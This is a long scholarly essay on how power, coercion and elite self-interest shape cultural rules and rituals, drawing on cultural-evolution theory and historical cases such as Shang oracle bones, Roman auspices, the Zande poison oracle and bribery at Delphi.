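In 1991 the anthropologist William Durham accused Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built much of the mathematical theory that Henrich uses, of a "radical individualism" that ignored coercion. In 2005 the historian Joseph Fracchia and the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin added that a practice can succeed or fail because of the power behind it. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, takes up both criticisms and points out that Richerson and Boyd left power and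 coercion off their list of the forces that drive cultural evolution. Both criticisms are about imposition, the spread of a practice by force or authority instead of by free copying. If imposition is common, many traditions had someone who chose or enforced them, however they began.

An experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues illustrates what the critics mean. Henrich has described the experiment as a demonstration of cultural group selection. In each of 30 rounds, players chose one of two groups and then decided how much to pay into a common pot. Players could pay to punish or reward each other in only one of the groups. Most began in the group without punishment, but contributions there collapsed as players left others to pay. Nearly all of them then moved to the group with punishment, where contributions rose almost to the maximum.

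Cofnas objects that real societies rarely work like this. The players chose whether to join a group that allowed punishment, whereas a hunter-gatherer who left the band could die. Everyone in the punishing group could punish everyone else, but serfs could not punish their lords. The players also could not talk, so nobody could persuade the others to adopt a rule together.

### When a ruler chooses the religion

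Lewontin's example comes from the German lands of the Holy Roman Empire, where the princes and the emperor agreed in 1555 that each ruler could enforce his own religion in his territory and expel people who refused it. Lewontin gave this as the reason Bavarians are mostly Catholic and Westphalians Protestant. On his account, the ruler's decision explains the religion of Bavarian peasants, so nobody needs to study how they picked their role models.

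The philosopher Tim Lewens replied that this greatly overrates what a decree can do. The princes tended to enforce whichever denomination already prevailed among their subjects, and people in the minority did not always convert when ordered to. Lewens is probably right that few rulers could change a population's faith by decree. But a prince who merely backs the majority can still do much to shape the religious map, even if he invents no doctrine and changes few minds. By expelling dissenters, he can keep a territory uniform for generations when migration and free copying might otherwise have made it mixed.

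Cofnas thinks Spain is a clearer case. In 1492 Isabella I and Ferdinand II ordered the country's Jews to convert to Catholicism, leave or die. According to Cofnas, more than two-thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholic, at least nominally. Monarchs can compel baptism far more easily than belief. Even so, many children in those families would have grown up around Catholic practice, and some of their descendants would have known it simply as tradition.

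Only some kinds of power cause trouble for the models. Cofnas borrows a list of four kinds from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz: influence, manipulation, force and authority. Some men shaved their heads under the influence of the basketball player Michael Jordan, who had shaved his. The models handle this easily, since the men were copying someone successful. A company also paid Jordan to endorse its underwear, which counts as manipulation because it used the same prestige bias to create a wish that buyers took for their own. The models can track this too, but an explanation of the sales that left out the payment would be poor.

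Force and authority are harder to explain through learning biases. Force removes the alternative, so it hardly matters whom the victim would rather copy. Authority depends on followers who accept a leader's right to decide. A Catholic who accepts the pope's right to settle doctrine will adopt the next ruling whatever its content, and learning biases can at most explain how he became a Catholic.

Authority and prestige are less distinct in practice than Cofnas's scheme suggests. When a Fijian mother avoids moray eel on a wise woman's advice, she may be copying someone she admires or obeying someone whose right to decide she accepts, and her behaviour would look the same either way. The scheme also sorts kinds of power by how hard they are to model, which differs from how much trouble they cause followers. Manipulation is easy to model, but it is more dangerous than force to anyone deciding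 whether to trust a source, because people are less likely to notice it.

Lewens considered several ways to account for power. Modellers could confine themselves to societies without large inequalities of power, treat rulers as part of the background, like the climate, or break power down into many small interactions between individuals. Cofnas finds none of these satisfactory. The first would exclude every modern society. Treating the German princes as background would omit a main cause of what happened in Germany. Breaking down the Spanish crown's power would show soldiers accepting the monarchs' authority and Jewish families weighing exile against baptism, but the two monarchs would still have set the direction.

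That last objection seems too strong. A model of the soldiers' loyalty doesn't need to explain what Isabella wanted, because historians can supply that. But the models do lack a general account of what powerful people want from rules and how much of it they can get.

### Self-interested enforcement

In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) propose that rules reflect the interests of those best able to enforce them, a hypothesis they call self-interested enforcement. They define rules as guidelines that everyone in a community knows and that someone enforces, including laws, taboos and customs. They exclude conventions such as driving on the left, which people follow without threats because everyone gains by doing the same.

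The hypothesis rests on four assumptions:

1. A person can tell how other people's behaviour affects her own interests.
2. She tends to prefer that they behave in ways that benefit her.
3. She uses punishment, reward, reputation or deception to encourage such behaviour.
4. People differ in how well they can do this.

Singh and colleagues point out that the usual models assume everyone loses the same amount by punishing. The models also assume that people punish for reasons unrelated to what the rule does for them, for instance because their neighbours do. Under these assumptions, punishment can keep almost any rule in place, however harmful, and competition between groups has to sort the good rules from the bad. If punishers care what a rule does for them, much of the sorting happens before any groups compete.

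The assumption most open to doubt is that people can judge how a rule will affect them. Maciej Chudek and colleagues, including Henrich, have argued that individuals and groups are usually bad at predicting how complicated processes will turn out. Singh and colleagues answer with examples. In one, from the Cheyenne of the American plains, two men quarreled after one borrowed the other's horse without permission. The chiefs settled the quarrel, then announced a new rule that nobody could borrow a horse without asking, and that they would whip a borrower who tried to keep one.

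That took little foresight, but a rule about poisons would take far more. A chief can see who brings him meat, but he can't see cyanide in a root any better than his subjects can. Causal opacity therefore limits designers as well as followers. An elite should find it easiest to shape rules about who gets what, and hardest to shape techniques whose effects nobody can observe.

Singh and colleagues derive eight predictions from their assumptions. Where power is unequal, rules should arise when powerful people enforce their preferences, and the rules should benefit them. The benefit should be more lopsided where the gap in power is wider, and less so where the powerful share more interests with everyone else. Where people are about equally powerful, they should recognize rules that suit them all and enforce them together. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, did this when they spent ten years working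 out a system of lots and rotation to stop overfishing and quarrels. The closer-knit such a group is, the more its rules should require individuals to sacrifice for the group.

The remaining predictions are that rules should change when power shifts, and also when enforcers learn of a rule that would serve them better. As an example of the second, legislatures in the American South borrowed racial segregation laws from one another after Reconstruction, the period that followed the Civil War. In Henrich's account, copying a neighbour often spreads a good practice. Here the copiers were the people who gained, and segregation spread although it harmed millions who had no say in it.

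### A chief, a village and two rules

An invented example can show how power and shared interests might combine. Its numbers do not come from Singh and colleagues. Suppose a chief and his villagers must choose between two rules for dividing what they produce. For simplicity, the villagers count as one party.

| Rule | Chief's payoff | Villagers' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 | 4 |
| Extractive | 9 | −2 |

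Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of the chief's payoff in the decision, and 1 − *w* the weight of the villagers'. The shared rule then scores 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*), which is always 4. The extractive rule scores 9*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or 11*w* − 2. With equal weights, the shared rule scores higher, 4 to 3.5. But the extractive rule scores higher once *w* exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55, so the chief needs only slightly more weight than the villagers to reverse the result.

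The chief's weight could come from weapons, allies or control of the food store. It would matter much less if the villagers could leave. If they could join another village and get a payoff of 0, they would have no reason to stay for −2, and the chief would lose his payoff of 9.

Now suppose nobody can leave and the chief decides alone, but he cares somewhat about the villagers, perhaps because they are his relatives or he needs them in war. He counts a share *s* of their payoff as if it were his own. The shared rule is then worth 4 + 4*s* to him and the extractive rule 9 − 2*s*, so he prefers the shared rule only when *s* is greater than 5/6, or about 0.83. A chief who cared half as much about the villagers as about himself would still choose to exploit them, because the extractive rule would be worth 8 to him and the shared rule 6.

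In this example, villagers do better to limit the chief's power than to rely on his goodwill, but the thresholds depend on the payoffs. If the extractive rule gave the chief a payoff of 5 instead of 9, he would need a weight of more than 6/7 to get it through. A chief who decided alone would then reject the rule if he counted just over a sixth of the villagers' payoff, because he would gain little from exploiting them.

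### Food, tribute and labour

Singh and colleagues draw their evidence for these predictions mostly from older ethnography, in which food taboos feature prominently. Ethnographers have described taboos that favour men, elders or both among the Sirionó and Sanumá of South America, the Aranda of Australia, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Etoro of Papua New Guinea. Baldwin Spencer and Francis Gillen, who studied the Aranda, thought the idea was evidently "reserving the best things for the use of the elders".

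These taboos look different from the Fijian ones, which target toxic species and end when a woman stops nursing. If old men eat a meat with no ill effects and forbid it to the young, protection from poison is an unlikely explanation. Yet a young man may find this hard to work out. Among the Malagasy of Madagascar, Jørgen Ruud recorded the warning that anyone who eats before his father will die young. A son who doubts this can test it only by doing something he fears will kill him, and if he survives the meal he may still expect to die early. Causal opacity makes such a threat easy to invent and hard to refute.

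Still, the elders' gain does not prove that they designed the rule. Singh and colleagues also select cases that fit, and do not count taboos that favour nobody. Ruud's study gives some idea of how many of those there might be. He listed more than 600 Malagasy prohibitions and prescriptions, and 39 of them governed dealings with authority figures, mostly fathers. Many of the others concerned plants, animals, tombs, pregnancy and birth. Some of these may have served fathers too, but the rules that obviously served those in authority made up less than a tenth of the list.

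Rules that favour the old also differ from rules that favour a class. A boy who gives up good meat at fifteen may enjoy it at sixty, so he could gain over a lifetime if he lives long enough. His sister would not have that chance where only old men may eat the meat.

The Kachin villages that Edmund Leach studied in the hills of northern Burma allow a closer comparison, because they shared much of their culture but organized power differently. In *gumlao* networks, lineages considered each other equals and each village ran its own affairs. In *gumsa* networks, lineages were ranked and one chief controlled all the settlements.

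| | Unranked (*gumlao*) | Ranked (*gumsa*) |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute | Villagers owe the headman nothing | Villagers unrelated to the chief give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they kill |
| Compensation for an offence | Does not depend on rank | Costs more if the victim has high rank |
| Sacrifices | Each village makes its own | Only the chief makes the major ones |

Every difference goes the way the hypothesis predicts, and the exemption for the chief's relatives is expected if he counts their welfare as partly his own. The weakness is that a chief who collects a leg of every animal has more meat to give his supporters, so the rule may be a source of his power as well as a result of it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that rules can shift power in this way, but they mostly treat the distribution of power as given.

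In 1955, Irving Goldman compared nineteen Polynesian societies. He classed the Maori, for example, as traditional, the Marquesans as open, and Tonga and Tahiti as stratified. Chiefs in traditional societies seldom used physical force. Chiefs in open societies seem to have used it mainly against outsiders, while chiefs in stratified societies inflicted what Goldman called "severe and capricious punishment" on their own people. The rules differed along with the use of force. In the stratified societies, more food went to chiefs and gentry, commoners lost their property rights, and elites took over ritual, which came to include human sacrifice.

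This pattern supports the prediction that wider gaps in power go with more lopsided rules, but less strongly than nineteen independent cases would, because Polynesian societies share ancestors and customs. Stratified societies were also more complex, which may explain some of what Goldman observed. It is also hard to judge a chief's power without counting the rules that favour him, and counting them makes part of the correlation true by definition.

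A change of rulers can make an existing institution much harsher, as happened with the labour tax known as the *mit'a*. Under the Incas, subjects owed the government periodic work. Some of it supported the priesthood and built up surpluses for the king, but some went into towns and a well-run postal service. The Spanish kept the system but required communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines, and the revenue went to the crown.

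Singh and colleagues attribute the change to the weaker overlap between the colonists' interests and the population's, and they also describe the colonists' aims as short-term. The first explanation is more convincing. The Spanish crown kept the mines supplied until the early nineteenth century, which suggests long-term planning, although individual officials may have wanted quick returns. The Spanish also had weapons and a market for silver that the Incas lacked, so the overlap of interests was not the only difference.

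The direction of cause is easier to see when power shifts before the rules change. Among the Suri of East Africa, younger men acquired guns and wealth, and the institutions through which older men and ritual leaders had kept order declined. Similarly, among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the rules limiting warfare broke down after young men obtained shotguns and M16 rifles in the 1990s. But that breakdown is different from the young men getting rules that favoured them. When a rule loses its enforcers, it may lapse without being replaced. Enga leaders later began to restore order with the help of the church.

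### Coalitions of the majority

*Hypocrisy and Corruption* (2018) describes a formal model in which powerful individuals can punish others more readily and escape punishment themselves. When the gap in power was large, a selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic by punishing them. This shows that a rule can produce a great deal of cooperation even when the people who enforce it do not follow it. When power was more equal, the group as a whole did the punishing, which resembles what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm believes about most of human history.

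Cofnas recounts that the nomadic hunter-gatherers anthropologists have described all insist on equality among men, and no man may give another orders. Boehm thinks maintaining this equality takes constant effort. Men whom a bully would otherwise dominate band together to keep him down, starting with gossip and ridicule and sometimes ending with expulsion or execution. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. The same coalition can enforce other rules, such as sharing meat, and Boehm argues that its members do so with an explicit idea of the society they want.

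One of Cofnas's examples comes from the Mbuti, who live in the forests of the Congo. The men set up nets in a semicircle, the women and children drive game towards them, and each man keeps what his own net catches. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others, but another hunter saw him. By the time he returned to camp, the rest had talked it over and agreed to treat him as an animal. He protested that he was a chief, and they replied that he could go and be a chief somewhere else. Leaving would have meant starvation for his family, so he handed over his meat. Cofnas remarks that Cephu could not have defended himself by saying he was following a neighbouring people's rules. A man cannot adopt another band's norms unless his own band agrees to.

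Boehm also searched records of 50 foraging bands and found 45 executions in 24 of the bands. The most common reasons were violence or sorcery that intimidated the group, but bands also killed people for theft, refusing to share meat and breaking taboos. He thinks the true number is higher, because foragers have learned to hide executions from outside authorities.

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten reject the idea that a coalition rules. They argue that foragers refuse to obey anybody, in which case there is no hierarchy to reverse and nobody has the power to impose a norm. Cofnas sides with Boehm, and the executions suggest he is right, since bands also punish thieves who never tried to give orders. Boehm's claims about the distant past are less secure. He dates the change to about 250,000 years ago, when people had begun to hunt large animals regularly and needed well-fed companions to do it.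 He infers this largely from foragers of recent centuries, and we cannot tell from spears and bones how a band treated its bullies.

If Boehm is right, the people who designed many moral norms gained from them, but these designers were most of the men who had to follow the norms. That is much less troubling than a king's edict. However, the equality Cofnas describes holds among men, so the hunters in a band could govern themselves somewhat democratically while the men as a group were still an elite relative to women and everyone else.

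Experiments give some support to the idea that people can foresee a rule's effects if they can talk to each other. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues let groups of eight discuss how to use a shared resource and vote on whether to introduce fines. Two groups that could do so before playing quickly agreed on a strategy and on penalties. Of four groups that first played ten rounds without discussion, only two adopted fines. Most of the people who voted against fines had taken part in an earlier experiment where fines were heavy and players used them for revenge. They were judging sensibly from experience, but that is less than designing a rule in full.

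A few people can also make decisions for a whole group. Among the Irakia Awa of New Guinea, a council of senior men decided to copy the pig-rearing practices of their richer neighbours, the Fore. Henrich presents this as one group learning from a more successful one, but Cofnas points out that the elders decided for everyone. When some young men later wanted to give up pigs, the elders would not discuss it. Other young people became Seventh-day Adventists, whose religion forbids pork, and refused to raise pigs. Nobody seriously punished them. The elders had considerable authority as long as people accepted it, but the converts had accepted a different authority.

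Cofnas concludes that the critics are right about moral norms, at least since the time Boehm thinks coalitions took control, but not about most practical techniques. Bands cared much more about whether a man shared his meat than about how he shaped his spear. This fits the earlier point that designers can shape only what they can observe, and it means that copying still explains manioc processing. Food taboos fall in between. They look like practical knowledge, but bands have killed people for breaking taboos.

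### Gods and mutual policing

Religion is hard to explain by either free copying or rule by elites. Many people believe in gods who punish selfishness. The usual evolutionary explanation is that such beliefs spread because they made groups more cooperative and therefore more successful. In *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) doubt this because the beliefs also occur in small societies and may have little effect on cooperation.

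They suggest that people promote these beliefs to control each other. Someone who worries that her neighbours will cheat, and thinks they would cheat less if they feared a god, has a reason to tell them that the god is watching. Her neighbours have the same reason to tell her. She might also gain a reputation for defending the public good. If everyone does this, the belief can become universal without a priest to impose it. On this view, every villager is a little like the shrewd man in the Athenian play, although most presumably believe what they say.

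Fitouchi and colleagues argue that people in a position to exploit others can use threats of divine punishment to extort benefits, whereas among people who depend on each other, such threats tend to protect what benefits them all. In another variant of this process, belief in the god becomes a moral duty in itself. On this account, who can threaten whom would matter more than doctrine in determining whether a religion is fair or extractive.

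The old theory of priestly fraud could not explain why people believed the priests in the first place. Fitouchi and Singh (2022), in *Supernatural punishment beliefs as cognitively compelling tools of social control*, give several reasons. Beliefs in supernatural punishment seem to explain misfortune, they fit a common intuition that wrongdoers get what they deserve, and people pay attention to threats. Holding these beliefs can also show others that a person is trustworthy. These reasons apply even if the beliefs are false and don't make anyone behave better. People will promote them as long as they think the beliefs influence how others behave.

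Singh and colleagues mention an Ona man from Tierra del Fuego who said that supernatural forces were real, but that there were also false beliefs that were useful for social order. They also note that in many small societies men have dressed up as monsters to maintain order and collect goods. Such reports show that some people saw the use of a false belief, but not how often this happened. It is hard to tell strategy from faith by what people say, because someone who sincerely fears a god will warn her neighbours just as a schemer would.

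### Whether group selection still filters the rules

Manvir Singh has since extended the idea beyond rules in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025). He tries to explain why societies around the world develop similar complex traditions, including shamanism, lullabies and systems of justice. His answer is subjective selection, in which people invent and keep whatever they think serves their goals. Parents keep the songs that seem to calm a baby, and the sick return to the healer who seems most powerful. A healing ritual can therefore spread without curing anyone, because people judge it by how well it appears to work.

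On this account, people reason more than Henrich thinks and tradition is less reliable. The account also has trouble explaining why the Tukanoans detoxify manioc every day. Singh himself says handwashing spread slowly because its benefits are delayed and irregular, and so hard to see. The benefits of detoxifying manioc are even harder to see. Either the processed food tastes better, as Mercier and Morin suggest, or blind copying still accounts for some of the most impressive traditions.

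Supporters of cultural group selection can accept almost all of this and reply that groups still compete. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* gives the general argument that selection between groups will follow if groups differ in their culture, pass the differences on, and succeed or fail partly because of them. The argument applies whether a rule came from an accident, a village meeting or a self-interested chief, because competition between groups still determines which rules last.

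Singh answers that selection between groups requires differences between them. If witchcraft beliefs appeal to people everywhere, every group will have them, and no group can gain an advantage by lacking them. Selection between groups may also be slow. Singh cites Joseph Soltis and colleagues, who used the rate at which groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Groups can copy each other much faster than that, but then someone has to decide that copying is worthwhile.

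People with the power to block a change may have reasons to do so. Singh and colleagues give the example of Nicholas I of Russia, taken from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Nicholas obstructed factories and railways because he feared that workers gathered in cities would organize against him. Lower officials can obstruct change too. Peter the Great wanted to copy European methods of government, but many of his reforms failed in the provinces because the officials responsible for them had nothing to gain. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, selfish rule seems to have hastened its own end. Two successive leaders taxed the economy so heavily that schools and roads fell apart, and one of them replaced the army with units loyal to himself. When rebels crossed the border from Liberia in 1991, the state could not resist them.

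Cases like Sierra Leone suggest that competition eventually removes extractive rules, but this depends on which kind of village wins. In the invented village, the shared rule produces 8 in total and the extractive rule only 7. The shared rule will spread if villages with larger totals outlast their rivals, but the extractive rule has the advantage if the winner is the village whose chief can pay the most soldiers, because it leaves him with 9 instead of 4.

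The Chinese state of Qin may have been a case of the second kind. Its minister Shang Yang introduced reforms that weakened the slave-owning aristocracy and strengthened the landlords whom he advised. The reforms also let the state mobilize people and resources for war on a scale its neighbours could not match, and Qin went on to conquer them and found the first unified Chinese empire. Group selection there favoured rules that helped states win wars, but those rules did not necessarily make Qin's peasants better off.

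## Priests and states that controlled rituals and oracles

Purpose is harder to establish in ritual than in laws such as Shang Yang's reforms in Qin, which were clearly deliberate. A king who leads a sacrifice may have arranged it to suit himself, or he may be doing what his grandfather did and fear the gods as much as his subjects do. To show that an elite shaped a ritual on purpose, a historian has to identify who changed it and find evidence of what that person wanted to achieve. The historian also has to distinguish between creating the ritual, choosing it and only enforcing it.

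Oracles are a good place to start because the people who consult them usually cannot check the answer.

### Shang kings and the cracked bones

The late Shang kings, who ruled part of north China from about 1250 to 1045 BC, consulted their ancestors and other spirits by a method similar to the Naskapi hunters'. Diviners heated hollows on the back of a cattle shoulder blade or a turtle shell until T-shaped cracks appeared on the front. According to the Asia Society, the diviners worded the propositions and ran the ritual, but with few exceptions only the king could declare what the cracks meant.

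People in north China had been burning bones for divination long before the Shang dynasty. The Shang kings reserved the reading for themselves and had the results carved into the bones. In Lackner's *Coping with the Future* (2018), a volume on divination in East Asia, Martin Kern puts the number of inscribed pieces found near the last Shang capital at about 150,000. Archaeologists have found many bones there with cracks but no writing, so divination did not require carving. Kern thinks the court did this very laborious work partly for display. Some inscriptions have large characters, neat symmetry and traces of colour, and some record the same divination several times.

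The best evidence of selection is the kings' success rate. Some inscriptions record both the king's forecast and the outcome, and the king is almost always right, which Kern calls "a statistical impossibility". Someone with an even chance of being right on each forecast would get twenty in a row right about once in a million attempts. Safe or vague forecasts would improve the odds, but a record this good suggests that the court seldom carved the failures.

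One well-known inscription does record a failure, in which a forecast about a child of Lady Hao, a royal consort, ends with the "unlucky" birth of a girl. Robert Bagley, who studies early Chinese art and writing, asks why a king would display a disappointment. Kern replies that the carving may have had purposes besides display, and that a royal birth may have been too important to leave out. He adds that the rare records that contradict a forecast all come from the early reign of Wu Ding. These contradictions are mild, such as rain on days other than those the king had predicted.

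The propositions also changed. Early diviners often put both sides of a question to the bone, for example that it would rain and that it would not. Keightley (1989), in *Forum*, reports 221 negative words in 1,730 inscriptions from the earliest period (12.8 per cent) and 5 in 734 from the last (0.68 per cent), excluding one negative word common in stock phrases. By the last period, the kings seem to have used the bones mostly to confirm plans they had already made. Scribal habit may explain part of the fall, however, since *Change and Standardization in Anyang*, a dissertation on the period, finds that Shang writing became more regular over the same two centuries.

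The kings controlled which answers counted and which ones lasted, but this doesn't prove that they were cynical. They may have believed every answer they read in the cracks. It also isn't clear who would have seen the inscriptions, because archaeologists cannot tell whether the court kept the bones above ground for long before burying them. If the inscriptions were meant for the ancestors, displaying them was closer to piety than to propaganda.

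### Omens in Roman politics

Roman politicians left much better evidence of motive, mainly because they accused each other of bad faith. Before an election, a law or a battle, a magistrate had to take the auspices, which meant asking whether Jupiter approved. According to the publisher's notice for *The Magisterial Auspices in Late Republican Rome* (2026), neglecting this could void a law, spoil an election or expose a commander to prosecution. Magistrates and augurs (priests expert in such signs) also had *obnuntiatio*, which *The Leges Clodiae and Obnuntiatio* (2009) describes as the right to obstruct popular assemblies by announcing unfavourable omens.

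Mark Antony's use of this power in 44 BC looks deliberate. He was both consul and augur, and he did not want Publius Dolabella as his fellow consul. In *Philippics* 2.81, Cicero recalls Antony telling the Senate many months in advance that he would stop the election, by the auspices if necessary. When the voting was nearly over, Antony said *alio die* ("on another day"), the ritual formula for a postponement, according to Dickinson College Commentaries. An augur could use the formula only to report a sign that had happened to appear, and nobody can foresee such a sign months ahead. Cicero was therefore justified in calling the omen a fake, according to another note in the same commentary.

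Cicero hated Antony and wrote the speech as a pamphlet, never delivering it, but it would have been risky to invent a boast that Antony made before the whole Senate. In *Philippics* 2.99, Cicero also accuses him of ignoring the auspices whenever his own interests were at stake. Antony's omen did not work for long, because Dolabella became consul anyway after Caesar's murder.

Roman augury is a less clear case. The historian Dio reports that divination from the sky took place once for the whole day and carried more authority than other auguries, so a magistrate could block a day's business by watching for lightning. In 57 BC the tribune Titus Annius Milo, who wanted to keep his enemy Clodius from holding office, put up a notice that he would watch the sky on every day when an assembly could meet. Whether he was also promising to lie depends on whether watching alone was enough to prohibit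 business. Lindsay Driediger-Murphy argues that it was, since the magistrate was still waiting for the god to answer. If so, Milo could obstruct the election without inventing any lightning. The reviewer of her book *Roman Republican Augury. Freedom and Control* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2020) disagrees, pointing out that Milo still had to hurry to the voting ground and announce an omen in person before the assembly began.

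Cicero, himself an augur, defended augury although he did not believe that it revealed the future. In *On Divination*, he says that Rome's founder Romulus was wrong to think it did, but he would keep the practice out of respect for popular opinion and because of its great service to the state. He also thought that earlier leaders had adjusted its rules. Lightning on the left was a good sign for everything except an election. In a passage that the Cambridge School Classics Project (2017) adapts for schools, he attributes the exception to "political expediency", because it let the leading men judge whether an election was valid. Montesquieu later called the auspices a bridle on the people, in an essay excerpted in Sententiae Antiquae's *A Sacrifice, Made Twice or Thrice* (2021).

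If Cicero was right about the exception, somebody wrote a ritual rule for political advantage, but he was guessing at the motives of people long dead. His defence is also weaker than it sounds. Stopping a reckless vote may well serve a state, but only a small class could use this device, and its members decided which votes were reckless.

Driediger-Murphy argues mainly that modern historians have made augury seem too convenient for the people who used it. She collects cases in which signs went against their wishes. In 216 BC, for example, the consul Paullus reported unfavourable auspices, and his colleague Varro called off an attack on Hannibal. In 162 BC two consuls gave up their office, against their own interests, because the magistrate who had presided over their election remembered a mistake in his own auspices, though a cynic could suspect that he disliked his successors. The reviewer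 in Bryn Mawr Classical Review accepts much of her argument but objects that she exaggerates how cynical earlier scholars had made the Romans seem.

Roman nobles held the veto as a class, but the rules made it hard for any one of them to control it. In *Noctes Atticae*, the Roman writer Aulus Gellius quotes an augur's handbook which says that consuls and praetors could spoil one another's auspices, while censors could spoil only those of their fellow censors. A magistrate who stretched the rules might therefore find a rival later doing the same to him.

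Roman patricians eventually lost their exclusive control of the auspices. In *Ab urbe condita*, Livy's history of Rome, a patrician speaker opposes plebeian consuls, arguing that only patricians possess the auspices. Livy composed the speech more than three centuries after the event, but the argument clearly served the patricians' interest in keeping the consulship. It failed, and plebeians won the consulship in 367 BC and seats among the augurs in 300.

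Omens also could not stop a politician with enough supporters in the street. In 59 BC Caesar's followers drove the consul Bibulus out of the Forum. Bibulus then stayed at home and kept announcing that he was watching the sky for omens, but Caesar passed his laws anyway. Berthelet describes a vicious circle in these decades, in which radical politicians provoked obstruction, including by omen, and the obstruction provoked violence. Cicero claimed that a law of Clodius abolished *obnuntiatio* in 58 BC, but *The Leges Clodiae and Obnuntiatio* points out that his own writings contain many later examples of its use.

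### The Zande prince's oracle

A ruler can gain a great deal from an oracle without tampering with its answers. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described such a case in his 1937 book on the Azande, whom he had studied in what is now South Sudan. To find out whether a man had committed adultery, or who had bewitched a sick relative, Azande gave a chicken a poison called *benge* and asked the poison to kill the bird if the answer was yes. They then gave the poison to a second bird and asked it to spare that bird if the answer was yes. A verdict stood only if both tests gave the same answer.

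This double test is equally likely to convict or clear the accused, however strong the poison is, as long as the poison's effect doesn't depend on his guilt. Let *p* be the chance that a dose kills a chicken. He is found guilty if the first bird dies and the second lives, which has a chance of *p*(1 − *p*). He is cleared if the first lives and the second dies, which has the same chance, (1 − *p*)*p*. If the poison kills four birds in five, each verdict has a 16 per cent chance, and in the other 68 per cent of cases the two tests contradict each other and give no verdict.

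The balance depends on giving both birds the same dose. If an operator gave the first bird a dose that kills 90 per cent of the time and the second a dose that kills 30 per cent of the time, the test would find the accused guilty 63 per cent of the time and clear him 3 per cent of the time. Evans-Pritchard thought deliberate cheating unlikely, since people also asked the same poison about their own health and safety and wanted true answers. Bias could enter more easily through the choice of names, because the oracle could convict only people whom somebody had asked about, and commoners did not ask about the nobility.

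A commoner could consult his own oracle, but the prince's oracle settled important legal cases, and nobody could overrule it. It also had to confirm that a death was the result of vengeance magic before the avenging family could consider the case closed. Evans-Pritchard noticed that this gave princes a view nobody else had. One family might believe its kinsman had died by witchcraft while another secretly counted the same death as its own revenge on a witch, and a prince who heard both accounts could notice the contradiction.

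As far as anyone knows, no prince invented the poison oracle, and princes seem to have trusted it as their subjects did. They enforced the rank of one oracle above the others. British rule showed how much this depended on courts. Colonial judges would not accept the oracle's evidence, so princes lost much of their power over such cases, while Azande went on consulting the poison at home. Evans-Pritchard also consulted it and found it as good a way as any of running his household, which suggests it was useful for reaching decisions but is hardly evidence that its answers were true.

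### Bribes at Delphi

Delphi was harder for any one ruler to control. At this Greek sanctuary a priestess, the Pythia, gave answers on behalf of the god Apollo, and cities that were often at war with each other consulted her. A king had no authority over her, but he could try to get the answer he wanted through bribery.

The fifth-century historian Herodotus reports that the Alcmaeonids, an Athenian family in exile, took a contract to rebuild the temple at Delphi and gave it a finer marble front than they had agreed to. According to the Athenians, they also bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan who came, on whatever business, to free Athens from its tyrants. The Spartans did so in 510 BC, although they were on friendly terms with the tyrants' family. They regretted it when they later learned of the trick.

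The other bribe dates from around 491 BC, when the Spartan king Cleomenes wanted to be rid of his fellow king, Demaratus, whose parentage was in doubt. The Spartans asked Delphi whether Demaratus was the son of the previous king. Cleomenes had won over Cobon, an influential man at Delphi, who persuaded the priestess Perialla to say that he was not. When the scheme was discovered, Cobon fled, Perialla lost her office, and Cleomenes left Sparta in fear. Demaratus never regained his throne, however, and went over to the Persians.

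The culprit in each story bought an answer from the oracle but did not create the oracle or its rituals. The bribe was worth paying only because most Greeks believed that most answers were not for sale. Delphi therefore had a reputation to protect, and its independence from any one city made it easier for the losers to complain. The exposed case is good evidence that people sometimes caught corruption, but it doesn't show how often they missed it, because an answer bought with an undiscovered bribe would have been recorded as the word of Apollo.

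Herodotus also describes an attempt to test oracles before trusting them. Croesus, king of Lydia, had messengers ask several oracles on the same day what he was doing just then. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, and Delphi answered correctly. He then asked Delphi about attacking Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. The tale is probably a legend that flattered Delphi, but its warning is sound. Croesus tested the oracle on a fact and then relied on it for advice, and a source that gets a fact right may still give advice that is ambiguous, mistaken or influenced by a bribe.

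### Officials and the goddess Tianhou

States have also tried to control which gods people worship. James Watson, an anthropologist who worked in villages around Hong Kong, wrote an influential account in 1985 of the worship of Tianhou, the "Empress of Heaven". She began as the spirit of a young woman on an island off Fujian and became a protector of sailors. From the twelfth century, emperors gave her increasingly grand titles. Officials supported her temples and disapproved of cults that the state had not recognized. Her worship displaced that of many local deities along the south coast. In one place Watson heard villagers say that Tianhou had eaten the local goddess whose shrine she took over.

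Officials gained from promoting a goddess with an imperial title, because she tied distant villages to the court and stood for calm seas and public order on a coast with many pirates. They chose her from many existing local spirits rather than inventing one, and gave her state support. Local elites helped because building an approved temple showed that a lineage was respectable and on good terms with the government.

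Watson argued that the state controlled how people worshipped Tianhou but not what she meant to them. Landowners, boat people and women could all burn incense to her while thinking of her quite differently, and officials did not much mind as long as the temple was of a kind they approved of.

The historian Michael Szonyi doubted even that much. In a 1997 article he studied the Five Emperors, plague gods worshipped in the city of Fuzhou. Officials repeatedly condemned the cult. Its followers responded by claiming that their gods were a different, state-approved group of five, and kept their own rituals. Counting temples by name would therefore have overstated the state's success. Szonyi called the standardization an illusion, and he and other historians developed the criticism in a special issue of the journal *Modern China* in 2007.

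The two accounts conflict less than the word "illusion" suggests, because Watson was tracing one unusually successful goddess while Szonyi was looking at gods that officials wanted to get rid of. Szonyi's evidence should still make historians cautious about every case that rests on a list of approved temples. If villagers could satisfy the state by changing a signboard, the spread of the approved name is weak evidence of what went on inside the temples. But a signboard can matter in the long run, as forced baptism could in Spain, because children grow up with it.

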